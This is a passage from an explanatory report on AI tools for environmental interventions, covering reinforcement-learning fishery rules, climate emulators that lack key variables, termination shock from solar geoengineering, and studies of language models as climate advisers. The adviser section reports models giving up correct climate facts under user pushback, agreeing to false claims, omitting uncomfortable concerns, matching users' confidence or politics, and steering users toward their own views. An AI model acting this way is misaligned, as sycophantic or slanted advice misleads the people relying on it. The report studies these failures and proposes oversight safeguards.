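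The later study *Using Machine Learning to Inform Harvest Control Rule Design* (Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues, 2025) does not assume perfect counts. It simulates walleye, a freshwater fish, in Alberta lakes, with 20 age classes and occasional years with a huge number of young fish. Managers see only an imprecise estimate of the total weight of the stock and, in one version, the average weight of a fish. The table shows the average score over 1,000 simulated years for three goals, so scores are comparable only within a column.

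| Harvest rule | Largest total catch | Steady catch | Catch of large fish only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard precautionary rule | 229 | 365 | 91 |
| Best constant harvest rate | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| Simple rule with optimised settings | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| Reinforcement learning, total weight only | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| Reinforcement learning, total and average weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

For the first two goals, reinforcement learning was no better than a simple rule with well-chosen settings, so managers would be better off with the rule, which they can read and check. For the third goal, the algorithm scored about 30% higher than any other rule, but only when its inputs included the average weight of the fish.

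Whether a missing variable matters depends on the goal. Average weight was useless for two of the goals and essential for the third, so data that are adequate for one goal may be inadequate once managers change it. The winning strategy waited for a large generation to mature and then took up to about three-quarters of the catchable fish in a year. A limit on the yearly catch would prevent such abrupt harvests but would also lower the score.

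### Emulators outside their training range

Reinforcement learning needs many simulated years, which makes fast emulators attractive as training grounds, but a large intervention takes them outside their training data.

*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI climate models trained on the weather of 1979 to 2014. The models reproduced the historical climate about as well as a conventional model, although some underestimated past warming. When the researchers made the seas 2°C or 4°C warmer in the simulations, the models' predictions diverged, so they can't all be right, but the correct answer is unknown.

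Henn and colleagues left carbon dioxide concentration out of these models' inputs because it rises so steadily that a network could infer the date from it and memorise when particular events happened. The models can therefore learn the effects of carbon dioxide only through sea temperature, which has risen with it.

*Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (2026) found that most of the emulators reproduce the cooling of the stratosphere, even though they have no information about carbon dioxide or ozone, the gases that caused it. Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) would break the link between sea temperature and carbon dioxide that they rely on, because it would cool the seas while carbon dioxide stayed high. The emulators would then probably produce the stratosphere of an earlier decade. The study also found that the emulators' estimates of past warming varied two to six times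 as much as those of physics-based models. One emulator matched the timing of a regular reversal of tropical winds, but only during its training period, which suggests that it had memorised the dates.

A model can forecast accurately and still make such errors. In *Investigating Inductive Biases for Machine Learning Emulation of Sudden Stratospheric Warmings* (2026), even networks with low forecast error misrepresented the atmospheric waves that drive sudden warmings. The largest errors were in the high-latitude stratosphere, where much of the aerosol would go under the best strategy for the British model. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) cites studies in which AI models reproduced extremes like those in their training data but failed on new ones.

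*Optimal scenario design for climate emulation* describes a method that repeatedly adjusts the emissions scenarios used to train a climate emulator. The resulting emulator predicted the effect of each type of emission more accurately than one trained on the standard scenarios. The method widens the range of an emulator's existing variables but does not add new ones.

### When every model lacks the same variable

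Soil moisture is an example of a variable that a whole group of models lacks. Rain soaks into the ground and evaporates over the following weeks, which cools the air. *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory* (Zhang, 2026) tested NeuralGCM and three emulators from one family. None of the four tracks soil moisture. Zhang measured how strongly evaporation depends on rain that fell two to four weeks earlier. From June to August, this link was only 17–23% as strong in all four models as in their training data.

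Other tests would have missed the problem. The three related emulators largely reproduced the temperature extremes in their training data. NeuralGCM also appeared to retain almost all the persistence of summer temperatures over land, so a reviewer who looked only at temperature would probably have approved it. But Zhang points out that an emulator without soil moisture cannot represent how a drought dries the soil and makes later heat worse. Dubey and colleagues used NeuralGCM as one of the models for replaying their cooling strategy, and that replay could not have shown whether a dry season under the strategy would lead to a hotter one.

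In *AI for Safe Climate Cooling*, Roesch, Bommer and colleagues (2026) propose adapting NeuralGCM to assess the risks of reflecting sunlight. They plan to use tools that explain a network's behaviour to find relationships it has learned wrongly. These tools could expose a false link between two variables in the model, but they cannot examine a variable the model omits.

Simple arithmetic shows why more models do not solve the problem. Suppose each model's error has a part that all the models share and a part of its own, and that the separate parts are independent. The typical error of the average of n models is then:

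error = √(shared² + own² / n)

Suppose each model's temperature error is the sum of a part shared by all the models and a separate part that is independent for each model. If both parts are typically 1°C, the typical error is about 1.41°C for one model, 1.05°C for the average of ten, and 1.005°C for the average of a hundred. Differences between the models reflect only the separate part. If that part were typically 0.1°C, the models would agree closely and still typically be wrong by about 1°C.

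Agreement between models shows that a result doesn't depend on the features in which they differ. If the same plan performs best in models with different cloud formulas, an error in one of those formulas is unlikely to be the reason. This is useful evidence that known uncertainties don't explain the result, and it is stronger when the models have little in common. Ten emulators trained on the same weather records provide much less evidence than ten independent models would.

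Zhang could find the lost link because the physical models and the weather records included soil moisture. Reviewers of an AI-designed plan can look for similar omissions by adding at least one model that contains something the others lack, and by asking which variables are absent from all of them. They can treat any missing variable they identify as a known uncertainty and measure it during the first stage. Even unanimous agreement among the models is not evidence about variables that nobody has identified, so it does not justify enlarging the first stage or relaxing its bounds.

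## What happens when an intervention stops

A stopping rule protects people only if stopping is safe. For SRM, that depends on how much warming the intervention is offsetting when it ends. Suddenly ending a large programme would cause rapid warming, known as termination shock, while ending a small one would have little effect on the climate.

### How the hidden warming appears

While operators use particles to reflect sunlight, greenhouse gases keep building up. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), an economics paper, uses the term "ecological debt" for the gap between the actual temperature and the temperature that the same carbon would produce without the intervention. When operators stop, the particles fall out of the air, but most of the carbon dioxide remains for centuries, so the planet warms towards the temperature it would have reached without the particles.

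A simple energy balance shows how fast this happens:

C × rate of warming = G − S − λT

G is the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap, S is the heat that operators reflect away, and T is the warming so far. λ is the extra heat the planet loses to space for each degree of warming, and C is the heat needed to warm the surface and upper ocean by one degree. As long as S equals G, T stays at zero. When S drops to zero, all of G goes into heating the planet. The gap between the actual temperature and the temperature without any intervention then shrinks by the same proportion every year:

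remaining gap = initial gap × e^(−t/τ), where τ = C/λ

The numbers for a worked estimate come from *The impact of abrupt suspension of solar radiation management* (Jones, Haywood and colleagues, 2013), which compared 11 climate models in which carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year. Sunlight was dimmed in the models for 50 years to compensate, then fully restored for another 20 years. At year 50, average warming was 0.12°C with dimming and 1.33°C without it, a gap of 1.21°C. The average τ was 6.3 years.

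Ten years after the stop, the formula gives 1.21 × (1 − e^(−10/6.3)), or 0.96°C, of previously hidden warming. Rising carbon dioxide adds about another 0.27°C, bringing the total to roughly 1.2°C. In the models themselves, the planet warmed on average 4.1 times as fast in that decade as in the runs without dimming, with individual models ranging from 2.4 to 7.0 times. Global rainfall rose 6.9 times as fast, though the regional pattern differed between models.

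Modeling the intervention as a dimmer sun leaves out the time real particles take to fall, which delays the warming without making it much smaller. If the particles' effect fades with a lifetime of one year, the hidden warming that appears in the first year drops from 0.18°C to 0.07°C, but the ten-year figure drops only from 0.96°C to 0.92°C. Using a single response time τ also understates the early warming, because land and air respond faster than the ocean.

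### What a sudden stop would do to living things

In 2018, Christopher Trisos and colleagues used simulations from four climate models, with moderate emissions, to calculate how fast species would have to move to stay in the same temperatures. The simulated geoengineering injected 5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, a quarter of what the volcano Pinatubo released in 1991, from 2020 until a sudden stop in 2070. Over the next decade, temperature zones on land shifted by a median of 10.4 kilometres a year. *Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, a commentary by one of the researchers, puts this at almost three times the speed without geoengineering. In the regions richest in mammals, the zones moved faster than the typical dispersal speed of 93% of the mammal species examined.

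These speeds measure exposure rather than extinctions, because a species that can tolerate more heat doesn't have to move at once. Many tropical species, however, already live close to their heat limits. The study also found that starting a programme suddenly could cause drought and forest fires in the Amazon, so an abrupt start is a concern as well as an abrupt stop.

*Impacts of stratospheric aerosol injection geoengineering deployment and termination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used several models to examine extreme weather in China. Within three to five years after injection stopped, temperatures and heat extremes there rose above the levels simulated without any injection. In Jones and colleagues' simulations, the global average temperature usually approached the no-injection level from below. Both results can hold because a region can overshoot that level even if the global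 average does not, so global estimates may understate the local danger.

### The case that people can avoid the shock

In *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, Parker and Irvine (2018) objected that researchers had studied the damage from a sudden stop far more than its likelihood. They argued that a shock would occur only if the cooling was large, ended suddenly, and stayed off for many months or longer.

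For the first condition, they propose a rough limit of 0.4°C on the cooling that a programme could suddenly remove. This assumes that about half of the eventual warming appears within a decade and that the fastest acceptable extra warming is 0.2°C per decade, the peak rate in an optimistic scenario of emission cuts. No definition of a dangerous rate is widely accepted, and anyone who tolerated only 0.1°C per decade would have to halve the limit.

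A larger programme could end gradually. At 0.2°C of warming per decade, a phase-out would take 50 years for each degree of cooling. Allowing 0.5°C per decade would shorten this to 20 years, but Parker and Irvine note that researchers generally consider such rapid warming dangerous. Any warming from continuing emissions would add to either rate.

The third condition gives operators time to recover from an accident. A month after a stop, 92% of the stratospheric particles would remain, and half would take more than eight months to disappear. Operators who restarted within a few months would prevent any appreciable warming. SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?*, an explainer from a website about reflecting sunlight, cites a 2024 study by Farley and colleagues that found a one-year interruption reduced the cooling by 20%, but the climate recovered quickly.

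Parker and Irvine recommend keeping spare aircraft and equipment, ideally in several countries, that could take over within months. They assume the initial hardware would cost about $50 billion and running it would cost $12.5 billion a year. The combined output of the 20 largest economies would have to fall by over 90% before maintaining the cooling cost more than 1% of what remained. By comparison, the Second World War reduced Europe's output by 21%. China or the United States could lose 70% of its economy and still pay for the whole programme alone with no more than 1% of what remained.

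If several countries had this capacity, no single government could end the cooling by shutting down its own fleet. Anyone who wanted a sudden stop would have to make all the others stop too. Parker and Irvine expect most opponents to prefer a gradual exit, much as opponents of a nuclear power station would not want it to melt down.

### War, collapse and linked disasters

The argument is convincing for local accidents. If an earthquake destroyed one air base, the others would keep working, and the programme could replace the lost flights within a few months. The argument is less convincing when the event that stops the programme also disables its backups.

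War is the clearest example, because a country could attack its enemy's spare aircraft as well as those in use, and wars often last longer than the reflective particles do. A state might also cancel the cooling without attacking any aircraft, through counter-geoengineering, which would add a warming influence or neutralise the particles. Parker, Horton and Keith (2018), in *Stopping solar geoengineering through technical means*, think that this possibility might deter countries from acting alone, but might also be destabilising. The possibility also weakens the claim that nobody could end the cooling unilaterally.

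Political collapse threatens the gradual exit more than the backup. Phasing out 1°C of cooling over 50 years requires a dozen or so successive governments to keep paying for a programme they have already decided to end. Governments could afford to maintain a backup, but they might not do so. Parker and Irvine acknowledge that societies sometimes neglect obvious precautions, as with the failed flood defences in New Orleans and the Fukushima nuclear plant.

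In a linked catastrophe, a nuclear war or a severe pandemic would stop the flights everywhere, and the survivors would then face rapid warming. Baum and colleagues argued in 2013 that this warming could conceivably turn the disaster into human extinction. Parker and Irvine respond that farming and health care would also fail in such a disaster, but they accept that the danger might be great enough to rule out SRM above a certain size.

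Simulations are little help in judging these cases. According to *Robust assessment of Solar Radiation Modification risks and uncertainties* (Sanderson, Baur and colleagues, 2026), ordinary climate scenarios leave out sudden political and economic events. This is reasonable for greenhouse gases, which act so slowly that short disruptions average out. SRM acts within years, so a change of government could affect the climate almost immediately. Sanderson and colleagues want scenarios that include such events and the political reactions to them. An AI system that optimised a plan in a scenario without such events would treat uninterrupted operation as certain.

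### A harm that demands a quick stop

Backup capacity protects against losing the cooling by accident, but it does not help if the cooling itself turns out to cause serious harm. A second fleet releasing the same particles at the same latitudes would cause the same harm.

Parker and Irvine consider this case unlikely because the harm would have to be worse than a termination shock yet escape notice while operators tested the programme and slowly enlarged it. They think such a severe effect would probably show up early, so they recommend starting slowly and monitoring carefully.

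This is a fair assumption for harms that appear quickly and grow with the dose, but not for slow ones. Suppose operators add 0.2°C of cooling per decade, and a harm that began in the first year takes 30 years to become visible. By then the programme is offsetting 0.6°C of warming, and a phase-out at the same rate takes another 30 years. The harm would continue for 60 years, even if everyone agreed to start the phase-out as soon as they discovered it.

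The Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water north, might be such a slow variable. *Exploring divergent long-term stratospheric aerosol injection scenarios* (Lee, Tilmes and Bednarz, 2026) reports 150-year simulations of SAI in one climate model. Two of them met the same three temperature targets. In the one with injection mostly at 15° south, the circulation kept weakening, though more slowly than without SAI. In the one with injection mostly at 30° north and south, the weakening stopped. Operators who monitored only the target temperatures would have had no reason to prefer either plan.

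This result also bears on how long simulations should be. In *Scenarios for modeling solar radiation modification*, MacMartin, Visioni and colleagues (2022) chose 35 years because regional climate patterns mostly settle within that time and operators can change their plans later. Lee and colleagues found that some ocean effects become apparent only in much longer simulations. Operators could still change the plan after discovering such an effect, but by then the programme might be too large to stop quickly.

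Operators could replace a harmful method while keeping the cooling. Parker and Irvine suggest developing different particles, injection sites or techniques as backups. In Lee and colleagues' model, for example, moving the injections might protect the ocean circulation without changing the global temperature. A varied set of backups is therefore more useful against unknown harms than several copies of one system. However, operators would be switching at short notice to a method that nobody had used at full scale and that had unknown failure modes of its own.

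Parker and Irvine concede that if several powerful countries can maintain the cooling, poor regions harmed by it may be unable to end it. The arrangement that prevents a sudden stop would then also trap those regions in the programme.

### How other interventions end

Interventions with the same cooling effect can end very differently. Tanaka, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Atmospheric Methane Removal as a Third Climate Intervention*, simulated SRM, methane removal and carbon dioxide removal with identical effects on the planet's heat balance, and then phased each one out over five years. Temperatures rebounded fastest after SRM. They rebounded more slowly after methane removal, because methane takes about a decade to build up again. After carbon dioxide removal they rose only part of the way, since the carbon already removed stayed out of the air. Adding Parker and Irvine's estimates for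 the two forms of SRM gives this comparison:

| Intervention | How long the cooling influence lasts after a stop | How much of the hidden warming returns |
|---|---|---|
| MCB | Days | All of it, starting within weeks |
| SAI | About a year | All of it, starting within months |
| Methane removal | About a decade | All of it, more slowly |
| Carbon dioxide removal | As long as the carbon stays stored | Part of it |

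Marine cloud brightening (MCB) uses shorter-lived particles than stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI). This makes MCB easier to stop if the particles are causing harm, but it also leaves less time to restart after an accident, so neither method is simply more reversible.

Some ocean interventions, such as adding minerals or nutrients that make seawater take up more carbon dioxide, belong in the last row. Ending one would not cause a termination shock if the carbon stayed in the ocean. Tanaka and colleagues assumed permanent storage and did not model any particular technique. For biological storage, they consider carbon leaking gradually a greater risk than a sudden stop. An operator could stop adding minerals in a day but could not remove those already dissolved, so the ecological effects might outlast the programme.

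### What does not return

The surface warms again within years once the particles are gone, but other parts of the climate take longer to return or never do. In Jones and colleagues' simulations, the ocean took up less heat during the 50 years of dimming, so in ten of the 11 models the surface was still slightly cooler 11 to 20 years after the stop than it would have been without dimming. The average difference across all the models was 0.19°C.

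In *Runaway Cooling From Large Solar Reductions Modulated by Ocean Overturning Circulation*, Chung, Yang and Vecchi (2025) changed the sun's strength by 1% to 6% in two climate models. Dimming cooled the surface more than an equal brightening warmed it, because growing ice reflects more sunlight. An operator therefore could not assume that stopping an intervention would have an equal and opposite effect to starting it.

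*Stratospheric aerosol injection to stabilize Northern Hemisphere terrestrial permafrost* (Morrison, Barnes and Hurrell, 2023) found that SAI kept the permafrost's temperature steady but was unlikely to fully stabilise its extent by 2069. MacMartin and colleagues list losses of permafrost carbon, polar ice sheets and ecosystems as changes that cooling may not reverse. These losses are an argument for intervening early, since *Response of Tipping Elements to Different Strategies of Stratospheric Aerosol Injection* reports that SAI could reduce the risk of abrupt change in many of these systems.

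After a termination shock, restarting the programme would lower the temperature again but would not bring back any species that had died out. Some surviving ecosystems might also have changed state and, like the lakes with hysteresis, need more than a return to the old conditions to recover.

### The 2020 rule on ship fuel

Sulphur from ships' exhaust forms particles that cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and brightening clouds, somewhat as marine cloud brightening (MCB) would. In 2020, an International Maritime Organization rule cut these emissions by about 80%. Yuan, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Abrupt reduction in shipping emission as an inadvertent geoengineering termination shock*, treat the rule as an accidental example of a sudden stop. The analogy is partial because the cooling was small and unintended. But the rule does show regulators stopping something because of a harmful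 side effect, since sulphur pollution damages people's health and they chose to end most of it at once.

Scientists disagree about how much warming the rule caused. They usually compare estimates of radiative forcing, the change in the planet's heat balance, in watts per square metre. The Clean Air Fund, a charity, gives a published range of 0.08 to 0.5. If a doubling of carbon dioxide adds 3.7 watts per square metre and eventually causes 3°C of warming, this range corresponds to about 0.06°C to 0.4°C of eventual warming. Parker and Irvine's limit for a safe sudden stop is 0.4°C, so the warming from the rule could be anywhere from far below that limit to about equal to it.

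Part of the disagreement comes from averaging over different areas. Yuan and colleagues estimate an average forcing of 0.2 over the ocean, which covers about 71% of the planet. If there were no effect over land, the global average would be 0.14. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre considers the estimate consistent with others of around 0.1.

Models disagree more deeply about clouds. *IMO2020 Regulations Accelerate Global Warming by up to 3 Years in UKESM1* (Jordan and Henry) estimates a global forcing of 0.139 W/m², mostly from changes in clouds, while four other climate models gave 0.06 to 0.09 W/m². The result depends on how many particles a model creates from each tonne of sulphur, because many small particles brighten a cloud more than a few large ones. *Recent Modelling Studies Systematically Underestimate the Warming from IMO2020 Shipping Regulations* (2026) argues that models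 create far too few particles and that the true forcing is two to four times the consensus. A referee called the sensitivity tests very useful but noted that they rely on a single model.

Researchers also disagree about how to convert forcing into warming. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the rule could make warming in the 2020s at least twice as fast as it has been since 1980. The Science Media Centre's expert objects that their calculation starts from 2020 observations, which already include some of the rule's effect, so they may have counted part of that effect twice. Simulations with a forcing of 0.13 W/m² put the average warming for 2020 to 2049 at only 0.04°C.

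Observations have not settled how much cooling was lost when ships cut their sulphur emissions in 2020, because natural changes in clouds and temperature obscure the signal. *Radiative forcing from the 2020 shipping fuel regulation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the forcing in its full title as "large but hard to detect". If scientists still can't agree on the lost cooling, even though ships had burned high-sulphur fuel for decades and the cut had a known date and size, operators may not know how much cooling a new programme provides until they stop it.

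### The size at which stopping is no longer a safeguard

Being able to stop SRM is a strong safeguard only while people can safely end the programme immediately. By Parker and Irvine's figures, they can do so up to about 0.4°C of cooling. Above that level, they can still stop, but it takes decades. The danger increases gradually with the amount of cooling, as *Tradeoffs inherent in solar geoengineering peak-shaving strategies* (2021) also notes, so 0.4°C is a sensible limit to set rather than a physical threshold.

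If a cooling programme causes unknown harm, the total harm done during a slow phase-out increases faster than the amount of cooling. If harm is proportional to cooling and operators reduce the cooling by 0.2°C per decade, doubling the initial cooling doubles both the yearly harm at the start and the length of the phase-out, so the total harm is four times as large. A phase-out from 1°C takes 50 years and does as much harm as 25 years at full strength.

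A programme can pass the limit even if no one decides to expand it. If operators hold the temperature constant while greenhouse gases add 0.2°C of warming per decade, the cooling will mask 0.4°C of warming after 20 years. Managers therefore need a limit on total cooling as well as a temperature target, and an emissions plan that allows the cooling to end. If the true cooling could be twice the estimate, as the dispute over ship fuel suggests, a programme should stop growing at an estimated 0.2°C to leave a margin for error.

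A cooling programme small enough to stop quickly might not reveal much. MacMartin and colleagues point out that a change in climate that is significant under strong cooling may be undetectable under moderate cooling. Expanding the programme would remove the option of a quick stop before anyone had learned about the harms most likely to require one.

Researchers have begun to propose formal standards for control, including *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements* (2026). Planners of an AI-designed programme would have to make a safe exit an explicit constraint, because an optimiser scored only on temperature could recommend a plan that nobody could safely stop.

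## Tests of language models as environmental advisers

Unlike the optimisers in climate simulations, which pursue a numerical target, language models (the systems behind chatbots) give advice in words, so their answers can change with the wording of a question and the attitude of the person asking. Some benchmarks still score AI agents on their results in a simulator, as *GCAM-Gym* (2026) does for agents that set a global carbon price. Researchers have also tested the advice itself, mostly on everyday choices, public policy and climate facts. Those findings apply to large Earth-system interventions only by analogy.

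### Existing and new policies

In *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (2026), Wynes, Shah and Milardović of the University of Waterloo tested whether chatbots prefer what is already in place. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes the main experiment. The researchers built 24 policy dilemmas by combining four topics (animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality) with three user roles and two phrasings. They varied the size of each trade-off from 1% to 100% and described every policy once as new and once as existing. Each of six chatbots received 4,800 prompts, for a total of 28,800. Another AI model sorted the answers into "proceed", "backtrack" or "unclear", and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand.

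In one pair of prompts, a political staffer asked whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advised against the pause. When the pause was already policy and the staffer asked about repealing it, the same chatbot advised keeping it.

On average, the chatbots advised going ahead about 70% of the time when a policy existed and 34% when it was new. DeWeerdt (2026), in *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action*, describes the models as 7.5 times more likely to advise staying the course than changing. But 7.5 is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of a "proceed" answer divided by the chance of any other answer. The frequencies differ by a factor of about two. The averages would give an odds ratio of 4.5, but averaging over different dilemmas shrinks this ratio. If half the dilemmas dropped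 from 90% to 55% and the other half from 50% to 12%, the odds would fall more than sevenfold in each half, yet the averages would be 70% and about 33%.

Switching to another chatbot would probably not help much. Only 6.2% of the variation depended on which chatbot answered, and two newer models showed the same pattern. The bias depended on the subject, since the researchers found no strong sign of it in advice on recipes or home heating. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports that chatbots recommended electric vehicles less often than people in the same country were already buying them.

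Some preference for existing policy is reasonable, because repealing a policy has its own drawbacks. The turbine example could also reflect a bias towards answering "no". PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which language models endorsed inaction in moral dilemmas more often than people did. The models also leaned towards answering "no", even where "yes" was the better answer to a logically equivalent question. A chatbot with that bias would reject both the pause and its repeal.

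A language model's bias against change may look like precaution before an Earth-system intervention begins. Once the intervention is running, the same bias would favour continuing it, so a model that advised against starting stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) might later advise against ending it. Managers can check for this bias by describing the same plan to the model twice, once as a new proposal and once as already under way. If the recommendation changes, the model should have to identify a drawback of switching that explains the difference.

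### Giving way when users disagree

UNESCO and University College London presented the report *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) says the report covers up to 33 models, nine datasets, 13 languages and 656 questions about climate policy. The researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise and fabricated evidence. Every model gave way, and accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) adds that the researchers could get some models to make false statements, including denying that carbon dioxide is the main cause of warming.

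Of the answers that changed, about eight in ten changed at the first disagreement. If the same share applies to the drop in accuracy, simple disagreement accounts for about 25 to 28 percentage points of the drop.

The researchers challenged only correct answers, so their test could reveal the harm from pushback but not any benefit. A good adviser should change its answer when it is wrong. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) examined both how models abandon correct answers under pushback and how they correct wrong ones. When a model could not finish reasoning, these looked like a single tendency to change the answer, and suppressing one suppressed the other. With enough room to reason, the two became distinct, and self-correction became the larger effect.

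Suppose a model initially gets a share a of its answers right. After pushback, it abandons a share c of the right answers and corrects a share r of the wrong ones. Pushback raises accuracy when:

(1 − a) × r > a × c

If a model first answers 90% of questions correctly and corrects half of its wrong answers when challenged, pushback improves its accuracy only if it abandons fewer than about 6% of its right answers. If it first answers 34% correctly and still corrects half of its wrong answers, pushback helps unless it abandons nearly all of its right ones. Challenging a model is therefore risky on settled facts and more useful on hard questions.

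In the UNESCO report, the best models answered 88–96% of textbook questions correctly, but even the strongest scored only 71–77% when asked whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a claim. The models were also asked whether two climate policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as the sum of their separate effects. Their average score was 33.8%, about what they would get by guessing among the three answers. This is a serious weakness in an adviser on ecosystems, where changes that are each safe alone can cause harm in combination.

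Accuracy also depended on language, averaging 88.6% in English and 78.3% in Swahili. People in East Africa who ask in Swahili about an intervention in their own region might therefore get worse advice than its foreign sponsors.

### Slanted advice that is harder to notice

A model can please a user without reversing an answer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists several ways, including omission (leaving out a relevant concern because raising it would be uncomfortable) and certainty matching (adjusting confidence to match the user's instead of the evidence). Either could keep the user from noticing that a plan leaves out a variable. For example, if the sponsor of a fish release writes that the plan is almost final, a model trained on papers about the species might still fail to mention that the fish eats native snails. A test that scored only false statements would not count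 this omission as an error.

A model's advice can also depend on the user's politics. Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026), in *Greener Than Humans?*, asked 31 models questions based partly on environmental surveys and found that the answers shifted to mirror the user's stated ideology. A conservation group and a mining company might therefore get different advice about the same river. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that research on such shifts rarely looks at what happens inside the model, and raises the question of whether the model's position changes or only its style.

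Models also steer users towards their own positions. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) tested six models on 220 contested questions. All six could argue either side at almost full strength with hardly a trace of their own view, but when a user asked for advice on the same questions, all six shifted towards that view. An agency therefore can't establish that a model is neutral by asking it to argue each side. This is still a good way to get counterarguments, and Wynes suggests asking a chatbot to make the case for doing something new.

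Even when a model objects, readers may miss the objection because models often mix it with hedging and agreeable phrases. In a study with 300 crowdworkers, *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that readers could take a model's objection to a false statement as neutral or even as agreement. An agency could require every recommendation to open with a plain "proceed", "do not proceed" or "not enough information".

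### Open-ended research

Advising on a new kind of intervention is more like research than a textbook quiz, because nobody knows the answer yet. AI research offers some evidence of how models handle such work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that agents can already make progress there on narrow tasks whose results are easy to verify.

Two case studies in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* went beyond such tasks. Agents had six days to answer the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors graded the work. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both results.

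An AI system giving environmental advice could probably also build something that works without answering the question correctly. For example, an agent could write a lake model that runs without errors and still recommend too high a phosphorus inflow, because code can run with the wrong loss rate. Two cases from another field can't establish how often an AI system would give bad environmental advice.

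Mistakes in environmental advice would also be harder to catch. The graders in the case studies had worked on the same question themselves, but nobody has that experience with an intervention being tried for the first time. A wrong answer about a lake that responds slowly could go unnoticed for decades.

### What nobody has tested

No published test appears to check whether current models, when they recommend an environmental intervention, name the variables missing from their data, state their uncertainty correctly, or withdraw the recommendation in response to new evidence.

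*Second-Order Policy Effects as State Transitions* (2026) is the closest existing test of whether an adviser notices missing variables. It compares eleven ways of judging a policy, including an ordinary policy memo and fixed rules such as "always run a pilot", and scores how many side effects each one identifies. A purpose-built simulator of side effects had the highest overall score and chose the same action as experts in 87.5% of cases. The paper tests methods more than current language models. Its scoring also needs an answer key, so an adviser gets credit only for side effects that somebody has already listed. Researchers could go a little further by giving a model records from a simulated lake that omit the phosphorus in the sediment, then checking whether it requests the missing data before recommending anything.

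An adviser's stated uncertainty is harder to test because the test requires many predictions. An adviser is well calibrated if about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence come true. With only 20 independent predictions at that confidence, a perfectly calibrated adviser could easily be right anywhere from 60% to 95% of the time. With 100, the range narrows to about 72–88%.

A test of whether a model drops its recommendations when it should would need to give it both good and bad reasons to do so. One useful score would be how often the model drops a recommendation after seeing contrary evidence, minus how often it does so after disagreement that offers no evidence. A model that always drops its recommendations would score zero, as would one that never does.

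### Safeguards for the decision

Even without such tests, agencies can limit the damage these weaknesses do. Before anyone acts, the agency should record what the AI system predicts for each monitored variable, with a range, a date and the observation that would count against the plan. It should record the same predictions for doing nothing. These records make it harder to overstate the results later and, over time, provide the missing test of calibration, although readings from successive months are not independent. However, accurate predictions don't prove that a plan is good, as Boettiger's simulated fisheries showed.

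The system that made a proposal should not review it or choose between it and a human alternative, because it would probably overlook the same things again. A new session of the same model is a weak substitute for an independent reviewer because it has the same training. The reviewer should not know who wrote the plan or whether its sponsor expects approval. If the reviewer is a language model, it also needs enough tokens to finish reasoning.

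A written list of unmeasured variables makes omissions easier to see. The proposer and the reviewer should each write one before seeing the other's. The agency can then estimate how many variables both have missed, using a method that ecologists use to count animals:

estimated total = (proposer's list × reviewer's list) / variables on both lists

If the proposer lists 12 variables, the reviewer lists 10 and six appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20. The two lists together contain 16, so about four are still missing. The estimate assumes that the lists are independent and that every variable is equally easy to think of.

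A named person should make the decision and keep every prompt and answer, including abandoned ones. Otherwise a sponsor could repeat or reword a question until the model gave the answer they wanted, and then present that answer as the AI's advice.

### Reviewers who share the gaps or defer

A separate reviewer is much less useful if it learned from the same data as the proposer. Suppose the proposer misses 30% of the important variables. If the reviewer also misses 30%, independently of the proposer, both miss only 9%. But if their shared training data leads the reviewer to miss 90% of the variables that the proposer missed, both miss 27%.

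Shared gaps also distort the estimate from the two lists. If nine variables appeared on both lists instead of six, the estimated total would be about 13, the number already listed. The agency might conclude that nothing was missing when the reviewer had only repeated the proposer's view. Reviewers with different experience, such as local fishers or a field ecologist, make this mistake less likely. But no reviewer will list a variable that nobody has identified, so the agency still needs a bound.

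People may also defer to language models. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that customers were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original, because the summaries were more positive. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes research in which AI writing suggestions influenced people's policy views and few of them noticed. In Wang's (2026) *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, US adults used ChatGPT to evaluate climate claims. Their trust in its answers depended mainly on their own characteristics, including age and familiarity with ChatGPT.

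These participants were shoppers and members of the public, and professionals may be harder to sway. In the American Airlines trial, most eligible flights did not follow the avoidance plan as written, so people with a familiar alternative do not always follow AI advice. But someone reviewing a plan for an unfamiliar intervention has no routine alternative to choose instead.

Reviewers should write down their own judgment before they see the AI's recommendation. The agency can also measure how much reviewers defer to AI by deliberately leaving a known variable out of each of a set of practice plans, then randomly labeling each plan as the work of a colleague or an AI system. If reviewers found 18 of 20 omissions in the plans labeled as a colleague's but only 11 of 20 in those labeled as an AI's, the agency would have good reason to hide the authorship of real plans or find other reviewers.

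## Field experiments and the limits of small tests

A field experiment takes place in a real ecosystem, where variables that no simulation includes can affect the outcome. It may therefore reveal unknown failure modes if it is large enough and runs long enough.

### Adding predators to a lake

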